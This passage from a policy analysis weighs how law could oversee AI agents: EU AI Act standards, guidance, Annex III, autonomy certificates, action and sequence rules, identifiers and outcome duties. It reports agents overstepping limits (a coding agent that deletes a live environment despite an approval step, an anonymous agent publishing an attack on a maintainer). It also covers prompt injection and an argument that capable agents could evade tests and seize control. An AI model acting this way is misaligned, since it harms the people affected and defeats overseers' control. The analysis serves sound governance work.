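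| Disclosure that several agents produced a result | System providers would have to tell users | Commission guidance, or possibly an amendment | Yes, but it only informs people |
| New uses within Annex III's existing areas | Providers and deployers would take on all the high-risk duties, including oversight | Delegated act by the Commission | Yes, if the agent serves one of the new uses |
| A new area, or a rule based on autonomy | The same duties for every agent covered | Legislation | Yes |

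### Technical standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

A standard gains legal effect once the European Commission has checked that it reflects the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows this "harmonised" standard meets the requirements it covers. So far this has happened once, in October 2026, with EN 18286, a standard on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems can use the standard to show that they comply with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system.

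Three of the unfinished drafts matter most for agents.

**Human oversight.** Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists human oversight as a separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which is still under development. The January 2026 drafts had combined oversight with logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must deal with systems that take many steps without a person involved. They infer this from the Act because the draft was confidential when they wrote.

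**Risk management.** The drafters finished prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a public draft from June 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that providers must consider a system's autonomy when they identify its risks. But the draft sets no acceptable level of risk, as StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* notes. Providers must set their own objective criteria, so a provider that tolerated one unjustified decision in 1,000 would have to defend that figure itself.

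**Cybersecurity.** CEN submitted the draft standard prEN 18282 for public comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Nannini and colleagues say the draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. They also expect it to address where a provider should enforce limits on an agent's access, and they recommend enforcing them outside the model. For example, an attacker could trick the model into ignoring an instruction not to transfer more than €100, but payment software that refuses larger transfers would still block the payment.

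Gardhouse and Oueslati complain that the Act names familiar attacks, such as corrupted training data, but not prompt injection. The draft's scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, has a similar list, but it does mention "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", which is probably broad enough to cover a hidden instruction in a customer's email. Even so, the draft may not tell providers how to stop such an attack. Nannini and colleagues found in April that the latest research on attacks against agents had come too late for the drafters to use.

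Gardhouse and Oueslati want the Commission to make sure that the standards cover how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how a provider should manage personal data that an agent keeps collecting in different contexts, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single right answer. Their example of such a task is allocating housing assistance, where an agent has to balance speed, fairness and the risk of fraud.

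The first editions of the standards may not contain full answers. National standards bodies normally comment and vote on a draft during a stage called the Enquiry, then hold a Formal Vote on the revised text. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that six of the most delayed drafts could skip the Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry. If a draft skips it, the committee deals with the comments only in the next version. So even if someone points out during the Enquiry that one of these drafts neglects agents, the first edition could still appear without a correction.

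The people on the drafting committee will also affect the answers. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the drafting, says in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that company representatives fill most of the seats and civil society is "barely there". It expects the remaining standards by early 2027. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

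Even an excellent standard on overseeing agents would not require anyone to oversee the refund agent. An overview on the Council of the European Union's website describes the standards as a way to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and those requirements do not apply to the refund agent's provider. The oversight standard could still help indirectly if a shop's contract required the software firm to follow it, or if the makers of customer-service agents adopted it in a voluntary code of conduct.

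### Guidance for model providers

The Commission has not asked for any standards on GPAI models, and it points model providers to the Code of Practice instead. Gardhouse and Oueslati find the duties of providers of models with systemic risk too vague where agents are concerned, and they want the AI Office to clarify three issues:

- **Foreseeable use in agents.** The Code already tells providers to consider how developers are likely to build on their models. Guidance could name the tools that every provider has to include in its tests, such as a browser, a command line and a payment service.
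- **Protection against loss of control.** The Code gives examples of safeguards but lets providers choose among them. Guidance could specify, for instance, that a command to stop an agent must also stop any other agents it has started.
- **Interactions between agents.** Some risks appear only when several agents work together and no single output is harmful. Gardhouse and Oueslati say the Code acknowledges such risks but does not explain how to reduce them, or whether model providers are responsible for them at all.

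The AI Office could publish this guidance without a change to the law. The guidance would not bind the courts, but model providers would have good reason to follow it because the same office can fine them. It would cover only models, so the software firm and the shop would gain no duties. If the guidance led a developer to test its model with a payment tool, the refund agent might become more reliable, but the shop could still leave it unattended all weekend.

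The Office does not appear to have published guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues found none in early 2026. Since then, the Commission has dealt with agents mainly in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification and its final guidelines on transparency, neither of which answers the three questions.

The European Commission also does not appear to have published its promised guidelines yet on how Article 25 applies to customers who change an agent's purpose. It plans further guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems. Neither set would help with an agent that stays outside the high-risk categories.

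### Agents from different companies

The most detailed proposals on interactions between agents are in Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Nugteren also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which sells agents and has signed the Code. She focuses on interactions between agents that belong to different companies, which nobody can see in full.

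For example, suppose hundreds of customers tell their personal assistants to get money back from the online shop. The assistants come from several companies, and each tries different complaints until one works. Every assistant does what its owner asked, and the refund agent follows the shop's policy each time. Each maker sees only what its own assistants do. The shop could see all of it only if someone looked at the payments together.

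Nugteren argues that testing each model separately cannot reveal such dynamics. She cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which two models working together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The models were Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, both now very old. As the paper's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, indicates, the experiment was about deliberate misuse. It is good evidence that separate tests can miss a danger, but weak evidence about how often ordinary agents cause accidents together.

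Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is also hard. Nugteren cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which an AI system identified the agent that had caused a task to fail in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and marked 15% to 30% of the cases as uncertain.

Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. Each provider can describe only what its own logs contain. The providers of the assistants and the refund agent, which are not listed as high-risk, would report to neither the AI Office nor a national authority.

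Nugteren makes nine recommendations. The main ones on testing and documentation cover high-risk systems and GPAI models. When providers can foresee that other agents will be involved, they would have to test how their products behave under competitive pressure or conflicting instructions. They would also have to state clearly when they had not done such tests. She accepts that nobody can test against every possible partner, and she wants the EU to try the methods in pilot projects before writing them into standards.

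Four of her ideas could reach unlisted agents:

- **Disclosure.** System providers would tell users when several agents had contributed to a result. Nugteren wants the Commission to clarify that Article 50 requires this. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a court might not accept such a broad reading without an amendment.
- **Identification.** Standards for communication between agents would include verifiable identifiers and shared rules on logging. The shop could then see that one assistant had sent 40 of the complaints. Nobody would have to use the standards unless a law or a contract required it.
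- **Purchasing templates.** The AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would help deployers write requirements for logs and safeguards into their contracts. This would suit a small shop that knows it wants a stop procedure but not how to ask for one.
- **Reports from outsiders.** Users, researchers and civil society groups could notify the AI Office of suspected incidents involving several agents. Article 85 already allows complaints about infringements, but an interaction can cause harm without anyone having broken the Act.

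These measures would make it easier to notice and investigate a problem. None would oblige the shop to assign someone to the refund agent.

### Dividing the work among three roles

Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*, by Oueslati and Staes-Polet, assigns measures for governing agents to model providers, system providers and deployers. In a short talk about the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet explains that the team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and arranged the measures they found by the Act's articles.

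The division of work depends on each company's knowledge and resources. To identify risks, the model provider would map the broad ways agents could cause harm. The system provider would use this map to develop more specific scenarios, and the deployer's task would be closer to filling in a form. For the refund agent, the model provider might warn that customers can manipulate the model through their messages. The software firm would turn this into a scenario about false complaints, and the shop would record its refund limit and who is on duty at weekends. Staes-Polet says model providers have a particular responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

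This division is sensible and addresses part of the "many hands" problem, because each company would know what the others expected of it. But its legal force depends on the Act's existing duties, and Staes-Polet calls it an open question which agents qualify as high-risk. For the refund agent, the measures for the software firm and the shop would be voluntary, including the form naming the person on duty.

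The Future Society also concluded that the coming standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues. It made this prediction before the standards were finished, and the drafts have changed since. Much of the criticism of the Act's treatment of agents comes from this one organisation.

### Adding agents to Annex III

According to Nugteren, The Future Society argued that the new risks from agents may justify updating Annex III. A new entry there would have a much larger effect than standards or guidance, because every agent it covered would need human oversight.

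Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. The criteria it must consider include how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how serious and how reversible the harm could be, and whether other EU laws already offer redress. Agents that move money or change live software would score highly on several of these criteria.

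Under Article 7(1), as adopted in 2024, the Commission can add a use case to Annex III only if the system is intended for use in one of the eight areas already there and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Both conditions apply however autonomous the system is. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which take account of the Digital Omnibus's new dates, still describe a power to add "new use cases" and do not mention new areas. On this reading, adding a new area for agents would require legislation.

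The Commission could probably add coding agents that change a water company's software, because critical infrastructure is already a listed area and a mistake could endanger the public. It could not add the refund agent, because online shop refunds are in none of the eight areas and the shop lost only money on the bad weekend. The Amazon outage would probably fail the second condition too, since it left some customers unable to see their cloud costs. Attacks like the one on Scott Shambaugh could affect fundamental rights, but writing blog posts about software maintainers is not in any listed area.

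Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo (2025) propose a more radical change, the "Risk Jump", under which an agent would automatically become high-risk once it reached a high degree of autonomy, whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks the Commission should seriously consider this principle when using its Article 7 power. However, that power covers only systems used in a listed area. The Commission could therefore apply an autonomy threshold within, say, critical infrastructure, but only Parliament and the Council could apply one to agents in general.

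Nugteren also wants a more precise test than autonomy alone. She would consider whether an agent can start work on its own, long after anyone gave it an instruction, and how sensitive its tools are. An agent that only searches the web would score low on tool sensitivity, and one with access to payments or email would score high. The refund agent takes little initiative because it waits for a customer to write, but it can pay out money. Whether it became high-risk would depend on how lawmakers weighed the two factors.

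Any such test must account for users' ability to change an agent's autonomy. Kiro asked for approval by default, but an engineer's broad permissions made that safeguard ineffective. If approval kept an agent below the threshold, providers would have an incentive to add an approval button that customers could switch off or press without reading. The current rules avoid this problem because human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list. A threshold based on what the agent can technically do, such as the largest payment it can make, would be harder to evade.

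### Cost, neutrality and another amendment

Cost is a serious objection to putting all autonomous agents on the high-risk list. A small firm that sells an invoice agent would take on all of a high-risk provider's duties, and its customers would have to assign overseers. The Commission describes the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate", and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the Digital Omnibus aims to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other laws. Nugteren doesn't estimate what an extension would cost. Her test would exempt agents with harmless tools, and lawmakers could exempt more by setting a high threshold. Cost is much less of an objection to standards and guidance, which could save companies money by clarifying how to meet duties they already have.

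A second objection is that the law should be neutral about technology, which Nannini and colleagues give as the reason the Act has no special category for agents. A rule for "agents" could become outdated if developers found a different way to build software that acts on its own. But a rule can refer to autonomy or payments without naming a design, and the Act already mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system and in Articles 7 and 14. Neutrality is a good reason to keep the word "agent" out of Annex III, but the annex can still take account of what a system can do.

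Lawmakers may also hesitate to change an Act they amended in July 2026. Many companies will already be classifying their products under the current list, and a new category could force them to start again. The new category would also need standards, and the committee has not finished those for the existing categories.

Nugteren replies that the postponement gives more time to get the rules for interacting agents right. This is persuasive for standards and guidance, which the EU has to finish before December 2027 anyway, but less so for a new area in Annex III, because the legislative process could easily run past that date.

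The Act also provides for regular reviews, which give lawmakers an occasion to change it. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year. In the version adopted in 2024, it also requires the Commission to report to Parliament and the Council by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas. By then the duties for Annex III systems will have applied for eight months, which may be long enough to measure compliance costs but probably not to tell whether the duties prevent harm.

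## Proposals for rules written specifically for agents

The AI Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is for. Some proposals would instead base duties on how independently an agent works, how capable it is, which actions it takes or whether anyone can trace it to a person. One test case for these proposals is a coding agent that changes a company's live software, as Kiro did at Amazon. Another is an agent like MJ Rathbun, which an anonymous person ran on open-source software and which published an attack on a volunteer.

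### Duties based on autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) mentions a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and the levels that regulators and carmakers use for automated driving.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is separate from the agent's capability. A simple agent that runs calculations all day unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role.

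| Level | User's role | What the user controls | A coding agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | Suggests lines of code that the developer accepts or ignores |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, edits the plan and can take over at any time | Writes the tests while the developer writes the feature |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Plans and writes the change, and asks the developer about preferences |
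| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems the agent cannot solve and approves consequential actions | Asks only before putting the change on live servers |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch | Puts the change on live servers without asking |

Feng and colleagues suggest basing "autonomy certificates" on the levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of instructions and tools, in a particular environment. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it, though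 minor updates might get a faster review.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise a person, or another AI agent playing the user, provides a little more help in each round until it reaches that rate. If the required rate is 90%, a coding agent that completes 70% of its tasks alone and 92% when someone approves or rejects its actions would be at level 4.

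This test could underestimate how independently a bad agent works. Suppose a company lets a coding agent run unattended, even though the agent reaches 90% only when someone gives it detailed feedback on its plans. The test would suggest level 3, but in daily use the agent works at level 5. The test is meant to measure autonomy separately from ability, but its result depends partly on how good the agent is.

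The certificates would inform people but would not oblige anyone to supervise an agent. Lawmakers could add that obligation, for example by requiring companies to assign an overseer to every agent at level 4 or 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is meant for agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

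A legal threshold between two levels could be hard to justify. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval from a user to earn money is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money alone. They also ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, suggests this is a real problem.

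Lawmakers would also have to choose a scale of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several that measure different things. One runs from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that perform every task without oversight or control. In another, the AI acts as a consultant to a person at level 2, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. A law that referred to "level 3" would therefore need to define it.

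A certificate for the coding agent would be most useful to a company deciding whether to buy it. A certificate for Kiro's default settings, which required approval, would not have covered the broader permissions Kiro had at Amazon, so someone there would still have had to notice the difference.

The certificate would suit MJ Rathbun, the anonymous agent, even less. The agent could edit its own standing instructions, and each edit might have required a renewal. An operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply for a certificate. The scheme would affect such an operator only if websites refused to deal with uncertified agents, which would also exclude hobbyists who cannot afford the tests. An agent at level 1 could need five rounds of testing, although a developer can save money by starting at the level it expects the agent to receive.

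### Duties based on capability

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, concerns "long-term planning agents", which might escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. The Center for AI Policy, a US policy group that interviewed Cohen in September 2024, quotes the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

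The argument begins with reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to act in ways that earn more. Because people can withhold the reward, an agent that planned far better than humans could collect more by taking control of whatever delivers it and making sure nobody could interfere. Cohen adds that the chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent would always have a reason to seek more security.

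This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do and has a realistic way to take over. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents could be harmless or even very beneficial, but argues that nobody knows how to build a highly capable one that would not escape if it had the chance.

Ordinary safety tests may not show whether an agent would bypass human control. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a page from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes how such a test might give the agent a real chance to do so. Testers could offer a fake opportunity instead, but Cohen expects this to work only until an agent recognises the test and behaves well to pass it.

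Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls, according to a published summary of the article. It goes further than the AI Act, which lets a developer release a model once the developer finds its systemic risk acceptable.

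The hardest part is defining "sufficiently capable". In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape and estimating the training and resources needed to produce them. Training computation could serve as a rough measure, but he gives no firm threshold. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because he thinks they would not pursue goals with superhuman skill. He said the language models of 2024 were trained mainly to imitate human text and only weakly through reinforcement learning. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so fewer models would clearly qualify for the exemption.

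*Position* (Osogami, 2025) argues that training computation is a poor measure for agents because much of their ability can come from computation they use while working. For example, two agents built on the same model could differ greatly in ability if one had a minute to plan and the other a week. The paper proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, judged by their sequences of actions. This would address the weakness in the training-computation threshold, but regulators could no longer determine an agent's status from its training alone.

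A ban on the most dangerous planners would prevent developers from building a coding agent capable enough to escape control. Kiro and MJ Rathbun caused harm without superhuman planning, so the ban would not have required anyone to watch them. It would also give no new duties to companies that use ordinary coding agents.

The proposal has an advantage over the others in that it does not depend on finding an anonymous operator, because nobody can download and run a dangerous model that no one has built. But a developer could move to a country without the ban. Cohen suggests export controls and treaties to address this, which take time and need other governments to cooperate. A developer might also avoid the ban by training just below a computation threshold.

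The ban would stop some systems that would have been safe, as Cohen admits, and the loss could be large. He does not expect researchers to draw a precise boundary between safe and dangerous systems soon, but he argues that governments cannot wait for one. This is reasonable if the risk of extinction is substantial, but it is a weak basis for regulating agents that handle refunds or write ordinary software.

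### Duties based on actions

A rule could instead apply whenever an agent does something consequential, such as paying money or deleting data, whatever the agent is for. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a technical scheme, TGP, that separates an agent's permission to take part in an action from its freedom to complete the action alone. At one level, the agent needs a person's approval or confirmation from something outside the agent before it carries out a consequential action. At the next level, it may act alone within set limits, and at the highest, it may also pass limited authority to other agents.

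With a scheme like this, the refund agent could prepare refunds of any size but pay only small ones without approval. Lawmakers could use the same distinction, although TGP is not a legal proposal. The following rules are hypothetical examples.

| Action | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Paying money | Limit each payment and the daily total, and require approval above either limit |
| Deleting data or a live system | Keep a copy that someone can restore, or get a second person's approval |
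| Publishing claims about a named person | Have someone read the text first |
| Starting other agents | Pass on the same limits and keep a record of each agent |

These duties would apply to unlisted agents, but only to some of their actions. An invoice agent could read documents freely and would need approval only for large payments. Kiro's plan to "delete and recreate the environment" would have triggered the second rule. Amazon might have complied by keeping a good backup, which would have limited the damage even if nobody was watching the agent.

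A duty to log would be a useful addition because companies may have a reason to avoid logging. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces detailed evidence a regulator can use against a company, whereas a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A general duty to log would remove that advantage, but it would also apply to harmless agents, so lawmakers might limit it to the listed actions and the steps that led to them.

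Any list of actions that require approval would be incomplete. Reed and colleagues similarly criticize the AI Act because its detailed procedures can encourage companies to tick boxes and miss risks that lawmakers did not foresee. A list that covered payments but not discounts, for instance, would have missed some of the actions that lost money for Anthropic's vending machine agent. A list that covered every "important" action would avoid such gaps, but companies would not know when to ask for approval.

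Companies could also split actions to stay below a threshold. An agent could make ten payments of €90 instead of one of €900, which is why the example above includes a daily total. Even so, the order and combination of an agent's actions can matter more than the size of any one.

### Rules that judge a sequence

Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take an agent's earlier steps into account. Before each step, software outside the agent would check which agent is acting, what it has done so far on the task, what it plans to do next, and relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. Each rule would then produce a score from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that the next step breaks that rule.

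One of their examples is an agent that prepares a report and emails it outside the company. Their rule against data leaks gives each source a sensitivity rating. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the rule divides the highest rating so far by the maximum possible rating. The following calculation uses a scale from 0 to 10 and invented ratings.

| Step | Highest rating so far | Score for an external email at this point |
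|---|---|---|
| The agent collects competitors' public prices | 1 | 0.1 |
| It reads the customer database | 6 | 0.6 |
| It reads unpublished financial results | 9 | 0.9 |
| It proposes to email the report to an outside consultant | 9 | 0.9 |

The same email would score 0.1 after the first step and 0.9 after the third. A rule based only on the email tool would treat both cases the same. A filter that searched the text for account numbers might also miss the problem, because a summary of secret results might not contain any.

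The company would choose what happens at each score. It might allow emails below 0.3, pause the agent between 0.3 and 0.95 so an employee could decide, and block anything higher. The employee would review only unusual emails, along with a list of the data the agent had read.

Kaptein and colleagues want each rule to give the same result for the same inputs. An auditor could then repeat the calculation and check whether the company applied its own rules. This would make the rules easier to enforce by law than a general duty to supervise an agent "properly".

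The calculation becomes less reliable when many rules apply at once. The software multiplies the chances that the step complies with each rule, then subtracts the result from 1. If ten rules each gave a score of 0.1, the combined score would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. The company might then stop a step that scored low on every rule. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules for a while without enforcing them, to see how often they would interfere with legitimate work.

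Nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' actions to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. In the paper's example system, from the company Kyvvu, the scores currently indicate only how serious a concern is. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, and the paper contains no experiments, so there is still little evidence that the approach works.

Coding agents, which can write and run code, are especially difficult to oversee. An agent might call a tool directly and bypass the software that checks its actions. It might also write a script that reads a database, deletes it and sends an email, which the checking software would record as a single step. The company would need to run the agent in a restricted environment and monitor what its scripts do there. This would be a considerable expense for a small company, but much less of a burden for a large one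 such as Amazon.

A sequence rule could have flagged the attack by the anonymous agent MJ Rathbun before the agent published it. The agent's code had just been rejected, and it had researched the person who rejected it and was about to publish a post naming him. But the operator owned the machine and could have switched the rule off. GitHub could have checked what the agent published through its service, but not what the agent had done elsewhere. GitHub would also have found it hard to apply such a rule to agents without checking people's posts too.

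### Identifiers, registers and named operators

A duty to supervise an agent has little effect if nobody can find the person who owes it. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed that agents receive IDs before deployment. In later work, Chan and colleagues (2025) described "agent infrastructure", meaning systems and protocols outside agents that influence how they interact with the world. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) summarises its three functions as linking actions to those responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and correcting harm.

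An identifier would let a website recognise an agent it has already blocked, and a register would let the website look up details about that agent. A named operator would give an injured person someone to contact or sue.

Large registers of agents already exist. The Almanac, part of the Agentverse platform, contained more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, Dey and Viradecha report. Anyone can look up an agent's address, the protocols it supports and what it can do. The register is meant to help agents find one another, and people can join the platform without permission. An agent's address comes from a cryptographic key, so it can show that two messages have the same source without revealing who that is. Lawmakers who wanted a register of the people responsible for agents would have to add a verified name or company.

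An agent's identity also does not yet transfer well between platforms. Microsoft, for example, has its own system of agent identities. Dey and Viradecha regard it as an open question whether an agent created on Agentverse could prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's cloud. Researchers have proposed digital credentials that would work across platforms, but a legal duty to use them would need an agreed standard.

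Registering every running agent would be impractical, because a coding agent may start several others for a few minutes and then shut them down. Registering the operator once and requiring all its agents to carry an identifier linked to that entry would take less work. This would also fit the rule's purpose, since it is the operator who can supervise the agents and pay compensation.

A public register would have added little at Amazon because everyone involved knew whose agent Kiro was. Giving Kiro its own identity inside the company could have been more useful, because Amazon could then have given it fewer permissions than the engineer and told their actions apart in the logs.

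The benefit would be much greater for someone in Scott Shambaugh's position. If GitHub had required agents to carry identifiers linked to verified operators, he could have asked a court to order the company to reveal the operator's name. GitHub could also have contacted the operator. Knowing that the agent's posts could be traced, the operator might have read them more carefully, though the requirement would not have obliged them to monitor the agent.

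An operator could avoid the system by letting the agent use an ordinary personal account. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an agent, but another operator could instruct an agent not to. A platform would then have to detect agents from their behaviour, and would sometimes mistake people for agents. To prevent evasion entirely, it might have to verify everyone's identity, which would endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and whistleblowers. A better compromise would be to let operators publish under a pseudonym while the platform keeps their verified name and reveals it only through a legal process.

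### Duties based on outcomes

Lawmakers could hold companies responsible for results instead of defining autonomy or listing actions. Reed and colleagues find this option useful but insufficient. Under an outcome-based duty, a company must achieve a certain result, such as processing personal data fairly, and in theory it doesn't matter why it failed. Their example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence.

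Reed and colleagues argue that these duties become less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance and are often more lenient with companies that follow it. They also expect companies to manage risks, which can reduce failures but never prevent all of them. The duties therefore become closer to due diligence, which demands more than reasonable care but does not guarantee an outcome.

Where there is no precise measure of success, they suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Other professionals could then judge whether it did, for example by asking whether a competent engineer would have deleted Amazon's live environment without a second person's approval. British law already sets a similar standard for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

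The human standard has a weakness when an agent works on a much larger scale. Suppose an employee and an agent each make one mistake in 1,000 refunds. An employee who handles 50 refunds a day will make a mistake about once every 20 working days, while an agent that handles 5,000 will make five a day. The agent causes far more harm in total at the same error rate, so the standard should probably take total harm into account.

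Reed and colleagues would combine such standards with duties for suppliers and largely automated supervision of running systems. They expect regulators to need their own AI systems for this. Gardhouse and colleagues also think that occasional checks don't give regulators the tools to oversee agents and intervene. Microsoft funded the research by Reed and colleagues, who are responsible for its conclusions. Their proposal would regulate suppliers as well as users, so it would not obviously favour an AI supplier such as Microsoft.

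An outcome-based duty would let a company with a coding agent choose backups, approvals or automatic checks, which could be cheaper than following a fixed procedure. The duty would have little effect on an anonymous hobbyist until someone had identified them, and by then the harm would already have happened.

### What governments outside the EU have issued

Governments have so far published more guidance than law on agents. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI that covers several of the ideas above. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, set points at which a person must approve an action, use technical controls and prepare users for their responsibilities.

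In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its topics include security, identity and communication between agents. The resulting standards would be voluntary unless a law or contract required companies to follow them.

The United Kingdom has binding rules for some related activities but not for agents as a group. Reed and colleagues describe the following measures.

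| Measure | Legal force | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding law | Using self-driving vehicles on roads |
| Critical third parties regime, introduced in 2025 | Binding on suppliers that the Treasury designates | A supplier's failure could threaten confidence in the financial system or its stability |
| Mills Review for the Financial Conduct Authority, 2026 | Recommendations | Use of AI in retail financial services |

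The critical third parties regime could eventually cover major AI suppliers. It would require them to assess themselves annually, test how they would cope with disruption, and run incident exercises. Its purpose is to keep the financial system running, so a designated supplier would not have to monitor an individual bank's refund agent. The Mills Review recommends that the financial regulator develop AI agents to help it supervise companies, but this would require further decisions. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues found that the British regulators they examined were still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI.

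None of these measures would have assigned an overseer to MJ Rathbun. Singapore's framework comes closest to addressing Kiro, the coding agent, because Amazon could have followed the framework's advice to limit an agent's powers and require approval. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't give any authority the power to check whether an agent can bypass an approval step, as Kiro did.

### Effects on oversight

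The proposals differ most in which oversight questions they address: who must monitor the agent, who can stop it, and who pays for the harm it causes.

| Basis of the duty | Who must watch? | Who can stop the agent? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody, unless lawmakers require an overseer at certain levels | The user, though at level 5 only with an off switch | No change |
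| Capability | Authorities monitor developers, not agents in use | Authorities, before anyone builds the agent | No change |
| Actions | Whoever must approve the listed actions | The approver, or software that blocks the action | No direct change, but a breach may be easier to prove |
| Traceability | Nobody | A platform that recognises the agent | The operator, if a court finds them liable |
| Outcomes | The company decides | The company decides | The company may face penalties, and compensation depends on the law |

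Rules based on actions are the most promising for the coding agent. A rule on deleting live systems would cover the action that caused the damage, and an authority could check compliance before anything went wrong. The rule would need to distinguish clearly between live and test systems, since developers delete test systems every day.

Regulating the anonymous agent would take at least two rules. One would require a person to read claims about named people before publication, and the other would link the agent to an operator. The review requirement would be almost impossible to enforce without that link, and the link alone would help only after the attack. Even together, the rules would not cover an operator who disguised the agent as a person and used a platform in a country without them.

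The refund agent's losses would still be difficult to prevent with these rules. Each €45 payment would fall below most approval thresholds, and a certificate or a registered name would not have prevented any of them. A daily limit would have worked, but lawmakers have less reason to impose one on a shop that bears its own losses than to require a backup before an agent deletes data that other people depend on.
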